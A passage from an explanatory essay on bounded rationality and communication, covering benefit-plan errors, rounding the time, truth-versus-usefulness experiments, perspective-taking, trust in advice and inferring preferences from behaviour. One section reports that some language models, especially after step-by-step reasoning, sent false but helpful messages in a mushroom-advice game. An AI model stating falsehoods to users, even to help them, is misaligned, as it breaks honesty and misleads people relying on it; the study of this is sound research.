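| Net cost with no medical bills | $2,904 | −$1,140 |
| Net cost with $4,000 of medical bills | At least $3,404 | $2,860 |

For almost all employees, the high-deductible plan offered a better range of possible costs than the other two plans. Most employees chose one of the others anyway and paid an average of $1,700 more a year. They were also 29% more likely to miss out on the employer's pension contributions. Employees who did both lost more than $7,000 in potential retirement savings over the four years.

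Leive and colleagues also surveyed employees about their reasons. Few said that choosing better would take too much time or effort, as one would expect if they were deliberately saving attention. Employees who chose badly were more likely to regret not paying more attention, or to say that the choices were too hard however much attention they paid. People who paid close attention to one benefit also tended to pay close attention to the other.

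At the end of the survey, participants could win money by answering extra questions about insurance and pensions. A higher reward made them 30% more likely to try, so effort responds to incentives, as Lieder and Griffiths's account of limited thinking predicts. But participants with lower incomes were more likely to try and less likely to answer correctly, so laziness can't explain why they chose dominated plans more often.

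### Whether information and experience help

Information seems to help only some people. Brooks and Hamman (2018) studied employees who had access to a new decision aid for choosing a health plan. Only 34% used it, and 78% of those who did still enrolled in a dominated plan. Only 10% of employees correctly answered every question on a test of insurance knowledge, and 65% of that group chose a high-deductible plan. This suggests that understanding matters but is hard to provide.

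People's choices may get worse with years of experience. In Switzerland, where every resident must have health insurance with standard benefits, new customers have to choose a deductible, while existing customers keep last year's unless they change it. Liu and Zou (2026), in *Little Learning, Large Inertia*, found that existing customers were 14 percentage points more likely than new ones to have a dominated deductible. Older people showed more inertia because they had been in the market longer, not because of their age. An agent that learned from its mistakes should have improved over those years.

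A study of school district employees in the United States comes closest to Salamon's picture. *When Less is More*, by the economists Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber, found that employees chose cheaper plans when they had fewer to choose from. Longer menus contained worse plans on average, and people did not make up for this by choosing better ones. The economists also tested whether long menus confuse people and make them choose less carefully, and rejected that explanation. Restricting the menu to well-chosen plans helped more than the best available way of giving people information.

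### The optimiser's reply

Defenders of the ideal model can point out that a plan is dominated only in terms of money, and people may care about other things. Someone with few savings may prefer a predictable premium to the risk of a $4,000 bill in January, even if she pays more over the year. In Leive and colleagues' survey, people who doubted that they could find $2,000 in an emergency were more than twice as likely to both choose a dominated health plan and miss out on pension contributions. Some employees said they would pay a higher premium to avoid deciding, each time they needed care, whether it was worth the money. Many kept choosing a dominated plan even after seeing a bar graph of what each plan would cost them.

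An observer who looked only at total costs would miss these real benefits, but they explain only part of the behaviour. Leive and colleagues estimated that the need to borrow for medical bills early in the year could explain 5 to 10% of the dominated choices. The link with emergency savings halved when they adjusted for how well people understood their benefits and finances. The bar graph reduced dominated choices by 17%, and the people who changed their minds after seeing it were more likely to have a dominated plan in real life. Their original choice does not look like a considered preference for predictable bills.

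The optimiser can also say that nobody knows what information is worth before she has it. An employee who has never heard of her employer's pension contribution cannot know that an hour of reading would earn her $500, so she may be acting sensibly on what she believes. This is a good defence of a new employee, but a much weaker one of someone who has read a survey explaining how much she is losing, or who has renewed the same dominated plan for ten years, because the optimiser must then also explain why that employee's beliefs have not improved.

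## Experiments on whether speakers simplify for their listeners

In the pension and insurance studies, economists could show that employees had chosen badly by pointing to an option worth more money. A rounded or simplified answer is harder to judge because its value depends on what the listener needs it for. Experimenters have therefore varied the listener's needs, or the effort an exact answer takes, and recorded whether speakers change what they say. A speaker who simplifies for her listener's sake should become more exact when he needs exactness, while his needs should make little difference if she simplifies out of laziness, caution or fixed habit.

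### Asking strangers for the time

Van der Henst and colleagues based their predictions on relevance theory, which Dan Sperber developed with the linguist Deirdre Wilson. On this theory, an answer's relevance increases with the number of true conclusions the listener can draw from it and decreases with the effort he needs to draw them. The answer itself doesn't have to be true. The stranger with an appointment at 3:30, for example, can rightly conclude from "ten past three" that he has plenty of time, even if that isn't the exact time.

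The experimenters stopped people in public places and asked, in French, whether they had the time. They did not look at anyone's watch, so they could not tell whether a particular person had rounded. Someone whose watch showed exactly 3:10 would say "ten past three" in any case. The researchers estimated the amount of rounding from the answers as a whole. One time in five ends in a multiple of five minutes, so if nobody rounded, 20% of answers should be multiples of five. If a share r of people round, the share of such answers should be 0.2 + 0.8r. Rearranging this gives

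r = (share of answers that are multiples of five − 0.2) / 0.8

For example, 65.8% of people with digital watches gave a multiple of five, so about 57% of them were rounders (0.458 / 0.8). The table shows the results of all three experiments.

| Experiment | Group | People | Multiples of five | Estimated rounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A university in Paris | Analogue watch | 49 | 98% | 97% |
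| | Digital watch | 38 | 65.8% | 57% |
| 2. A shopping centre in Lille | Ordinary question | 44 | 95.5% | 94% |
| | Asker is setting a watch | 42 | 59.5% | 49% |
| 3. A park in Paris | 16 to 30 minutes before the asker's appointment | 40 | 97.5% | 97% |
| | 0 to 14 minutes before it | 59 | 79.7% | 75% |

The first experiment tested whether people round the time out of laziness. Rounding saves effort with an analogue watch, but with a digital watch it takes more effort than reading out the digits. More than half of the people with digital watches appear to have rounded anyway. The group was small, so this estimate could easily be off by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction, but it is still far from zero. People with analogue watches rounded much more often, and laziness probably explains some of their rounding. The experiment does not rule out habit, since someone who has always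 said "ten past" might keep saying it with a digital watch, or caution, since digital watches can also be wrong.

In the second experiment, everyone had an analogue watch. The experimenter either asked the usual question or held up his own watch and said that it was going wrong. Rounding fell from 94% in the first case to 49% in the second. If people had rounded only because they distrusted their watches, found reading the exact minute tiresome, or had a fixed habit, they should have rounded just as often in both cases. Many people were evidently able and willing to give the exact time, but did not normally do so. The half who still rounded may have been lazy, cautious or following a habit, and the results do not show which.

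Holding up a watch strongly hints that the asker wants the exact time, so people may simply have been responding to that hint. The researchers removed it in the third experiment. The experimenter always asked the same question and mentioned an appointment at, say, 2:30. A two-minute error matters little to someone with twenty minutes to spare, but at 2:28 an answer of "half past two" might make him think he has run out of time. Rounding fell from 97% to 75% as the appointment got closer. The experimenters did not know what the researchers expected, so they are unlikely to have influenced the answers.

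About half the people in Lille gave the exact time when the need for it was explicit, and about a quarter of those in the Paris park did so when they had to infer the need. However, the appointment was always at the end of a half-hour period, so people asked close to it were also reading a different part of the watch face. This probably does not explain the result. If people normally rounded 97% of the time in the first half of the period and 75% in the second, analogue watch wearers in the first experiment, whom the experimenter approached at random times, should have rounded about 86% of the time, but they rounded 97% of the time.

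Together, the experiments show that laziness, caution and fixed habit cannot explain all the rounding. A more flexible habit still could, if people have learned to be exact when someone seems pressed for time. They might follow that habit without thinking about the listener's interests, and would then be serving those interests indirectly, as the driver with the seat belt serves her own health.

The speakers also gained almost nothing. Someone who rounds the time on a digital watch does a little extra work for a stranger who is unlikely to return the favor. This could be a small example of the concern for others that Batson studied, or of a general habit of courtesy that usually benefits her.

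*Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions* (Gibbs and Bryant, 2008) reported four further experiments on how people answer questions about the time. People again often rounded, and Gibbs and Bryant also analysed what else people said and how long they took to reply. They argue that a pause or an "um" helps the listener interpret the answer, for example by showing that a rounded time is good enough. But a speaker may also pause because she is still reading her watch, so a hesitation is weaker evidence of consideration for the listener than a change in rounding.

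### Choosing between truth and usefulness

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, studied statements that are plainly false, unlike a rounded time, which is barely false. They adapted the game from their earlier simulations, replacing the coloured shapes with mushrooms of different colours and patterns. Each participant played a guide advising a tourist, who had to pick one of three mushrooms.

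Suppose green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a solid pattern 0 and stripes −1. The best mushroom in front of the tourist is red with spots, and the worst is blue with stripes. Telling him that green is worth 2 would be true but useless, because none of the mushrooms is green. Telling him that spots are worth 2 would be false, but would lead him to the best mushroom. Telling him that spots are worth 1 would be true and useful.

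In the first experiment, participants could choose any of 30 messages. In the second, they saw one message at a time and used a slider to show how strongly they preferred saying it to staying silent. Some messages were false but useful, and others were true but unhelpful. The researchers gave some participants neutral instructions and encouraged others to favour either truth or usefulness.

They then estimated how much weight people gave to each aim. In their model, the score of a message is

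λ × usefulness + (1 − λ) × truth

where usefulness is the value the tourist can expect from his choice, and truth is 1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. A speaker with a λ of 0 cares only about truth, and one with a λ of 1 cares only about usefulness. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a software version of the model, lists the values of λ that best fitted people's answers.

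| Instructions | Experiment 1: choose a message | Experiment 2: say it or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Favour truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Favour usefulness | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A false message scores 2(1 − λ) lower on truth than a true one, so it is the better choice only if it improves the tourist's expected result by at least 2(1 − λ)/λ. With neutral instructions in the first experiment, this threshold is about 1.6 points. A guide with these priorities would say something false to save the tourist from a mushroom worth −3, but not to get him one that is only slightly better. The threshold rises to about 3.7 points for people encouraged to favour truth and falls to about 0.35 for those encouraged to favour usefulness.

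Sumers and colleagues concluded that people try to be both truthful and helpful, and trade one off against the other by degrees. With neutral instructions, people were more willing to make a false statement the more it would help the tourist. Neither a strict rule against saying false things nor complete indifference to truth would produce this pattern.

The two weights for neutral instructions, 0.55 and 0.75, also differ considerably. In the first experiment participants could look for a message that was both true and useful, but in the second they often had to choose between truth and usefulness. The weight may therefore depend partly on the task, so neither figure should be treated as a measure of how honest people are in general.

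These results are a problem for the view that truth matters in conversation only as far as it is useful. If that view were right, λ should have been 1. A defender of relevance theory could reply that the tourist might use the advice again when choosing another mushroom. The 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues showed that a false message can be harmless for one choice but harmful over many. Participants who had this in mind would have seemed to value truth for its own sake when they were thinking of later choices. An experiment could separate these explanations by making it clear to participants that the tourist will choose only once and then leave.

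### Showing someone how to do a task

Simplifying isn't the only way to help an audience. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2016 in which people did extra work so that a watcher would understand them.

They began with a model of a teacher who picks the actions that best reveal her aim. Suppose a woman wants to show a friend that she is walking to the café and not the bank. People going to the café are equally likely to take the main street or cross the square, while 80% of those going to the bank take the main street. Suppose also that her friend initially thinks both destinations are equally likely. If he sees her take the main street, he should think there is a 38% chance that she is going to the café (0.5 / 1.3). If he sees her cross the square, he should think there is a 71% chance (0.5 / 0.7). She should therefore cross the square, even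 if it is no quicker.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid towards one of three goals. Some won a bonus for reaching the goal. Others were showing a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. Every route ended at the goal, so the partner could have learned its location from any of them. The people showing a partner still took the more revealing route more often, in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal.

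They also swerved more on the way to a goal for which the model predicted no difference between the groups. Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerving was meant to show more clearly that they were heading straight for that goal. This may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact, and almost any odd route could be interpreted as a signal of something.

The second experiment was a stronger test. It used a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which was either safe or took away 2 points. Fifty-eight people knew which colours were safe. Those simply doing the task went efficiently to the goal. Those showing it to someone else walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain white ones, and sometimes went round in loops. On average, they returned 1.38 times to tiles they had already visited, compared with 0.10 times in the other group.

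A watcher who thought they only wanted to reach the goal would have taken these loops for mistakes. The researchers tested that explanation by comparing two models, and a model of a teacher fitted the routes better than a model of someone who planned efficiently but made random errors. They also tested an algorithm that uses a person's movements to work out which tiles are safe. It came closer to the true values when it learned from people who were demonstrating the task than from people who were simply doing it, although its designers had built it to learn from the second group.

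However, the detours took time but did not lose people any points, and the two groups earned about the same from the task itself. In both experiments, people who were showing also received more money if the watcher did well. The results are good evidence that people know how to make their actions informative, but not that they would accept a loss to do so. The people with digital watches provide better evidence of unpaid effort, although the effort was tiny.

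### Sharing the effort

How much a speaker should say depends on how much work the listener will do. Suppose a man at dinner asks his friend to pass "the glass". There is a 30% chance that she can see a second glass that he can't, and in that case she will pass the wrong one half the time. If a mistake is as bad for the two of them as 10 units of effort, the expected loss from the short request is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 units. He should add "with the chipped rim" if the extra words take less effort than that. But suppose the friend considers what he can see from his chair, and so passes the wrong glass only a fifth of the time, which reduces the expected loss to 0.6 units. If the extra words take 1 unit of effort, the short request is better for the two of them as long as her extra thought takes less than 0.4 units.

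Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018) built a model of this kind in *The division of labor in communication*. On their account, people decide how much to consider another person's point of view by weighing the effort against the expected benefit. They usually do best somewhere between ignoring it and adopting it completely, and the best amount also depends on how much effort they expect from the other person.

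They tested the model with a task in which a speaker tells a listener which objects to move around a grid. The speaker cannot see into some of the cells. In a well-known version by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, listeners often reached for an object that only they could see, although the speaker could not have meant it. This seemed to show that adults are surprisingly poor at taking another person's perspective, but the speakers in that experiment were the researchers' assistants, reading from a script.

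Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman found that ordinary speakers give more informative descriptions when some cells are hidden from them. A speaker who knows that another mug may be behind a screen will say more than "the mug". The scripted descriptions did not allow for hidden objects, so they were less informative than listeners had reason to expect. Listeners made fewer errors as they learned how little the descriptions helped. Some of their early mistakes may therefore have come from a reasonable expectation about speakers rather than an inability to take the speaker's perspective.

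### Misjudging the listener

Speakers can only simplify well if they know what their listeners know. Hawkins and colleagues discuss an older view that people start from their own perspective and adjust it until the result seems good enough. This process, which is the same as anchoring, would leave speakers and listeners with some bias towards their own point of view. The bias tends to be greater when people have other demands on their attention, which fits the idea that perspective-taking takes mental effort, but it can still lead people to misunderstand each other.

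Elizabeth Newton showed how large the error can be in a 1990 study at Stanford University. She asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and predict how many a listener would recognise. They predicted about half, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. Presumably, the tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine the taps without it. In 2002, Keysar and Anne Henly found a milder version of the error in speech. Speakers who said ambiguous sentences aloud overestimated how often listeners had understood them.

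A speaker who overestimates her listener will leave out things he needs and use words he doesn't know. She will also tend to keep an exact rule when he needs a simpler one, because she thinks he can follow it. A short message is therefore poor evidence that she has considered his limits, since she may have left out a step because it seemed obvious to her. The expert described earlier, who underestimates the public and gives everyone a crude rule, makes the opposite mistake. Newton's result suggests that this mistake is less common, at least when speakers aren't thinking about how the audience differs from them.

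### Listeners who take messages literally

Leaving something out is also risky if listeners don't consider why the speaker chose her words. In *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, Mayn, Duff and colleagues (2025) tested whether listeners consider this when the speaker is a simple computer program. Participants knew that the program chose at random from the true messages available to it.

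In a typical trial, participants saw a green square, a green triangle and a third object, and the program's message was "green". The program also had a message for "triangle" but none for "square", so it would always describe the square as "green" but the triangle as "green" only half the time. If the square and the triangle were equally likely to be the object described, the chance that the message referred to the square was 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two-thirds.

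Most participants gave each green object a 50% chance. Of the 79 people in the analysis, only one came close to two-thirds in the first round. The researchers then had some participants list every true message for each object before answering. They listed the messages correctly 95% of the time, but their answers to the main question did not improve, so they apparently had the necessary information and didn't use it.

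But in similar games with an adult speaker, most people conclude she means the square, because she could have said "triangle" if she had meant the triangle. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, people were more likely to take an ambiguous message literally when they thought it came from a child. Mayn and colleagues conclude that people readily think about a speaker's intentions but seldom calculate the probabilities of other messages she could have sent.

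A speaker can therefore leave more unsaid when her listener believes she chooses her words carefully. The naive listeners in Suzuki's model may not be a fixed part of the population, because the same person may look for implied meaning in a colleague's email but take an automatic notice literally.

### What listeners reward and distrust

If speakers simplify because it benefits listeners, one would expect listeners to value simplification. *Relevance Is Socially Rewarded, But Not at the Price of Accuracy* (Altay and Mercier, 2020) reports two online experiments with 801 people, in which listeners rewarded speakers for relevant information, but not if it was inaccurate.

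People seem to anticipate this when they share political news. *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth* reports three surveys in which the more accurate people thought a headline was, the more they expected sharing it to improve their reputation. They also expected to gain more from headlines that favoured their own party, but accuracy mattered more for those headlines than for others, so party loyalty did not make up for falsehood.

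Rounding is compatible with both findings, because the conclusions people draw from it are true. A speaker who cares about her reputation therefore has a selfish reason to prefer rounding and omission to useful falsehoods such as the ranger's rule. This may also partly explain why people in the mushroom game gave weight to truth.

Listeners also consider what a speaker has to gain. Suppose half of all credit cards are good for a customer, and his neighbour recommends one. If she recommends only good cards, the card is certain to be good. If she recommends any card that pays her a bonus, the chance stays at 50%. If he thinks she is equally likely to be either sort of person, he should put the chance at two-thirds. A purely selfish adviser recommends twice as many cards, so she would make two-thirds of the recommendations he could hear.

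*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (Oktar and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgements with a more detailed model of this reasoning. In its first experiment, 626 American adults considered advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. For the credit card, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signed up.

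People trusted the recommendation less when the adviser had more to gain, and more when they thought the adviser cared about them. A large bonus also reduced their trust less when they thought the adviser cared. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and payment, the correlation between the model's predictions and the average judgement was at least 0.94 in each scenario. However, the researchers had fitted three of the model's parameters to the same answers, which made a close match easier. The second experiment, with 555 people, was a harder test. When the adviser and the listener shared the rewards, a larger incentive made people trust the advice more, as the model predicted, while a simple rule of distrusting anyone with a financial interest would predict the opposite.

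The participants knew exactly how much each adviser stood to gain, but real buyers seldom know this about a seller. A suspicious buyer may walk away from an honest seller who says only that his car is "good", so the seller has a reason to offer the inspection report even to buyers who probably won't read it.

### Language models in the mushroom game

*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) tested seven language models on the mushroom game. Developers have since replaced all seven, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they compare models and people on the same scale. The table shows the weight each model gave to usefulness when choosing from 30 messages, with and without step-by-step reasoning before answering. The comparable weight for people given neutral instructions was 0.55.

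| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Developers made Llama 2 Chat and Mixtral Instruct by further training the models above them on human judgements of their answers. In this experiment, that training made the models' messages more truthful and more useful. Step-by-step reasoning made most of the models more useful but often less truthful. Llama and Mixtral's written reasoning focused on helping the tourist, and they then sent more false but helpful messages. Models did not need to send false messages to be useful, since GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and generally useful.

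The second test, like the one with people, forced a choice between truth and usefulness. With neutral instructions and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo did not make false statements, however useful they would have been. When Liu and colleagues told it to consider only helpfulness, it was more likely to make a false statement the more the statement would help, as people were without that instruction. The GPT models favoured truth more strongly when the advice was about houses or restaurant meals instead of mushrooms.

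These results describe how the models chose, but not why. A model might adjust its answers to the tourist's needs because it has learned a pattern from human conversation, without aiming at the tourist's welfare. The strangers in Paris may have learned when to be exact in much the same way, so the same doubt applies to them.

In 2025, Addison Wu and colleagues, including Oktar and Sumers, tested language models as listeners. In short, controlled scenarios, the models discounted advice from speakers who had something to gain, much as people do. With sponsored online adverts, which contain a lot of other information, the models' judgements were much further from those of a rational listener. They improved when the researchers drew the models' attention to the advertiser's intentions and incentives.

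## How to tell a hidden purpose from a mistake

Van der Henst and colleagues had decided what a considerate speaker would do before they asked anyone for the time. Observers usually notice an odd act first and then look for a purpose that would explain it. They will always find one if they can assume any aim or drawback they like.

Hodgson (2012) points out in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* that people sometimes take $10 for certain over a 2% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. Their choice refutes the claim that they maximise expected money, but an economist can still claim that they maximise utility if they are assumed to dislike risky bets.

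A defender of the ideal model can explain even a preference cycle in this way. Suppose a man chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The defender can say that the Z the man rejected differed from the Z he accepted, perhaps because an hour had passed. Some such difference always exists, so Hodgson concludes that no behaviour could refute the claim that people maximise utility. He adds that the claim is not true by definition, since people might in fact maximise nothing.

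Hodgson's conclusion is right about the bare claim, but more specific versions of the claim are easier to test. If an hour's delay reversed the man's preference, other delays should affect his choices too, and an experimenter can check whether they do.

### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They studied computer programs meant to learn what people want by watching them. Such a program has to work out a person's goals and, at the same time, her "planner", which is whatever turns those goals into behaviour, including her reasoning and all her biases.

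One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice holds a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Based on the cards she can see, the chance of that is 1 in 990, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold and let Bob take the money already bet, or call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. She calls. The table, adapted from this example, gives three explanations for her choice.

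| Alice's goal | Alice's planner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | Good: she works out that Bob's winning pair is very unlikely | She calls |
| To flatter Bob by letting him win | Poor: she takes his confidence as proof that he has the winning pair | She calls |
| To lose money | Reversed: she always picks the act that serves her goal worst | She calls |

More observation could rule out some hidden purposes. If Bob showed Alice that his hand was losing and she still called, she would evidently not be trying to let him win. But observation can never distinguish an Alice who wants money and plans well from an Alice who wants to lose money and always picks the worst act for that goal. The act that wins the most money is also the worst act for losing it, so the two would behave identically in every hand.

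Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any goal and any behaviour, some planner connects the two. In the simplest case, Alice follows a fixed list of responses whatever her goals are. The result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably distinguish a hidden purpose from a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, because it takes only two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are also close to the shortest possible. One is that Alice has no goals and just follows her list. Another is that she plans perfectly and her only goal is to do exactly what she does.

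They also argued that the explanation most people would accept is longer than these, because it has to describe each of a person's biases and how strong it is. They gave reasons for this conjecture but did not prove it. One could object that the shortest description of Alice's behaviour might itself consist of a sensible goal and a sensible planner, since listing everything she would do could take far more space than saying that she wants money and is fairly good at poker. The absurd explanations would then be no shorter than the sensible one, because each would have to contain it. This objection seems strong, but even if it is right, the reversed explanation is only a few symbols longer than the sensible one, which is a weak reason for being confident about what Alice wants.

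If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. One version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it is above 50%. Another might estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it is below 50%. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if the quantity labelled as her chance of winning actually measures that chance, and a human brain has no such labels.

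Alice's beliefs are also unknown. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we ascribe beliefs to someone by assuming that she is perfectly rational and then revising downwards as necessary. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, objects that there is no principled way to revise. A perfectly rational student who knew the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem, which no real student does. We also can't assign each person a single level of ability, because a mathematician may follow a long proof in her own field and miss a short one in another. An observer who can adjust Alice's beliefs as well as her goals and her planner has even more ways to explain the same call.

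### Inferring goals with some assumptions

People often agree when they judge someone's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Programs that infer goals also need such assumptions.

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational: they usually choose what is best for their goals and make small errors more often than large ones. The assumption fails when errors are systematic. Suppose a woman sets out for a vegetarian café, but on nine evenings out of ten she stops at a doughnut shop on the way. A program that assumes noisy rationality will infer that she prefers doughnuts.

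In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that infer preferences and biases together. Such a program can test whether the woman prefers the café but gives in to temptation when the doughnuts are near, by searching for behaviour that would separate the two explanations. If she sometimes takes a longer street that avoids the shop, and the street has no other attraction, temptation is the better explanation. However, the program can reach this conclusion only because its designers specified how temptation affects behaviour.

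In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to make a program learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Learning how people plan gave better estimates of their goals than assuming the wrong bias did. But the program could learn this only by using an approximate method of planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy more than the learning improved it. They concluded that programs would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

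Knowing the kind of bias may still not be enough. In a December 2024 paper, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examined agents that discount the future hyperbolically, like a person who plans to wait for a larger reward but takes a smaller one when it is near. They proved that such agents' behaviour generally reveals too little about their goals for an observer to work out what would serve those goals best.

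The 2026 experiments on language models raise a similar difficulty. Chawla and colleagues found that several consistent rankings often predicted a model's choices better than one noisy ranking did, but better prediction doesn't show whether the model is pursuing any of those rankings.

### Holding tastes fixed

Economists can limit the possible explanations by assuming that people's basic tastes are the same and do not change. Stigler and Becker (1977) defended this approach in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. The title is a Latin saying, usually taken to mean that it is pointless to argue about tastes because everyone's are different. They suggested instead that it is pointless for the same reason as arguing about the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everybody and will still be there next year.

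On this view, an economist who sees two people behave differently should look for a difference in their incomes or in the prices they face. Stigler and Becker thought that appealing to a change in taste usually meant giving up on finding an explanation, since a change in taste can account for any behavior. They included time and effort in "price", and assumed that people use goods, time and skill to produce what they really want.

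Consider a woman who listens to more classical music the more of it she has heard. Stigler and Becker say she has become better at appreciating music, so each hour gives her more enjoyment, even though it looks as if her taste is changing. Suppose an hour of listening at first gives her one unit of enjoyment and later gives her two. Each unit then takes half an hour instead of an hour. If she responds by tripling her enjoyment from two units a week to six, her listening rises from two hours to three.

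Heroin works in reverse, because each dose makes later doses less effective. Suppose a dose gives a man two units of euphoria at first and only one later. If he cuts back from two units of euphoria a day to one and a half, he needs one and a half doses instead of one. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria from it, although his desire for euphoria has not changed.

Economists can test these explanations by measuring how consumption changes when prices rise. The woman's listening grows only because she responds strongly to the price of enjoyment, while the man's heroin use grows only because he responds weakly to the price of euphoria. A tax should therefore reduce consumption a good deal for a habit like hers and only a little for one like his. If heroin users cut back sharply when the price rose, that would be evidence against this explanation of their growing use.

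Stigler and Becker point out that a man who accurately foresaw the effects of heroin and used it anyway would be worse off if someone stopped him. But a man who had badly misjudged the effects might respond to prices in the same way. So a user's response to a tax could support their explanation of why his use grew, but it would not show that starting was a good decision.

The main objection to this approach is that unobserved skills and costs can be as flexible as unobserved tastes. If a man stops listening to jazz, an economist can say that his skill at appreciating it has decayed. But if the only evidence is that he has stopped listening, the economist has merely renamed the change in taste. Hodgson makes a related point about Becker's later work. Becker claimed that assuming rationality led to many testable predictions, but in Hodgson's view each prediction depended on further assumptions,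 and the evidence tested those assumptions rather than rationality itself.

Stigler and Becker conceded that their hypothesis was "trivial", because it says only that economists should apply ordinary economic reasoning as widely as they can. They asked readers to judge it by how useful its results are. That is a reasonable defence of a research method, but it doesn't support the claim that any particular odd act has a hidden purpose, which needs its own evidence.

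### Tests that a hidden purpose could fail

The ranger tells visitors that the shore path is never safe after lunch. Suppose an observer thinks she is equally likely to be simplifying for them or to believe the rule herself. He estimates an 80% chance that she will walk the path on a safe afternoon off if she is simplifying, and a 10% chance if she believes the rule. If he then sees her on the path, he should be about 89% confident that she is simplifying (0.8 / 0.9). If she stays away, he should be about 18% confident (0.2 / 1.1).

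Suppose she stays away, and he then says that a considerate ranger would stay away too, in case visitors saw her. If he lowers the 80% to 10% for this reason, both explanations fit her absence equally well, and he is back at 50%. He may be right about her motive, but he needs a different test, such as watching a stretch of the path that no visitor can see.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to every test of this kind, so the observer has to make some assumptions, for example that the ranger enjoys a walk, does not want to drown, and keeps the same aims from one week to the next. But these assumptions are modest, and they let him compare two or three specific explanations instead of every possible combination of goal and planner. Five kinds of test are especially useful.

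#### Removing or changing the audience

If people do something for an audience, they should do less of it when nobody is watching, or do it differently for a different audience. Stigler and Becker used this idea to explain fashion, which they thought people follow to gain social distinction. If so, there should be fashions in clothes and furniture but not in car pistons, which nobody sees.

When behaviour changes with the audience, the change doesn't show whom the behaviour benefits. A used-car seller who gives more detail to an expert buyer may be adapting to what the buyer can understand, or he may be afraid of being caught. Behaviour that stays the same in private is also hard to interpret, since it may be a habit the person first acquired for other people's sake.

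#### Varying the proposed cost

An observer who thinks someone makes errors to save time should test this by changing how much that person's time is worth and keeping everything else the same. Lieder and colleagues did this in their 2018 experiments on anchoring, and people adjusted their estimates less when the penalty for taking longer was higher. If their errors had nothing to do with saving time, they should have made the same errors in both conditions.

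This kind of test can show that people do less of something when its drawbacks grow, but not that they cut back by the right amount. A man who takes ten minutes to choose a sandwich when he is free and eight when he is busy is sensitive to time, but eight minutes may still be far too long.

#### Raising the stakes

If people choose carelessly because little depends on the choice, they should take more care when more depends on it. Hodgson reports that some economists use this reasoning to defend the claim that people maximise their monetary rewards. They accept that people often fail to do so in experiments, but argue that the failures mostly disappear when the rewards are large and people have time to learn.

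Raising the stakes can also raise the cost of pursuing a hidden purpose, which makes the results ambiguous. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Suppose a woman refuses £1 out of £10 but accepts £1,000 out of £10,000. She may not have thought carefully about £1, or she may be willing to give up £1, but not £1,000, to punish an unfair offer. A more informative test would keep the sum at £10 and have a machine choose the division at random. If she was being careless, she would probably still refuse £1, but if she was punishing unfairness, she would have nobody to punish and should accept.

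High stakes also can't help people who do not know what to do, like the child in Salamon's comparison who takes a calculus test.

#### Informing the agent

Someone who has made a mistake should usually want to correct it once she understands it, while someone with a hidden purpose has no reason to change her choice. This test works well for dominated options, such as the unclaimed pension contributions.

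The test is less clear when people disagree about what the mistake is. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied choices between gambles in which many people break the independence axiom. Armstrong and Mindermann note that participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. They may have recognised an error, or the researchers may just have been persuasive. Researchers could check by giving different participants equally good arguments for opposite answers. If people move towards whichever answer they hear defended, their change of mind is poor evidence that they were wrong before.

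People who do not change may have understood the information but failed to act on it, as we would expect from Salamon's argument. It helps to make the change very easy, for example by letting an employee switch pension contributions by ticking a box on the page that explains her losses.

#### Predicting new behaviour with costs fixed in advance

This is the most demanding test, because the observer can no longer adjust the explanation to fit the result. Stigler and Becker provide a model that one could use in this way. A woman buys the same product regularly, and can either compare prices every time or keep going back to the same shop. Comparing prices takes time, but the longer she goes without doing it, the more she overpays. They show that the best number of purchases between comparisons is approximately

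r = √(2C / (δ × p))

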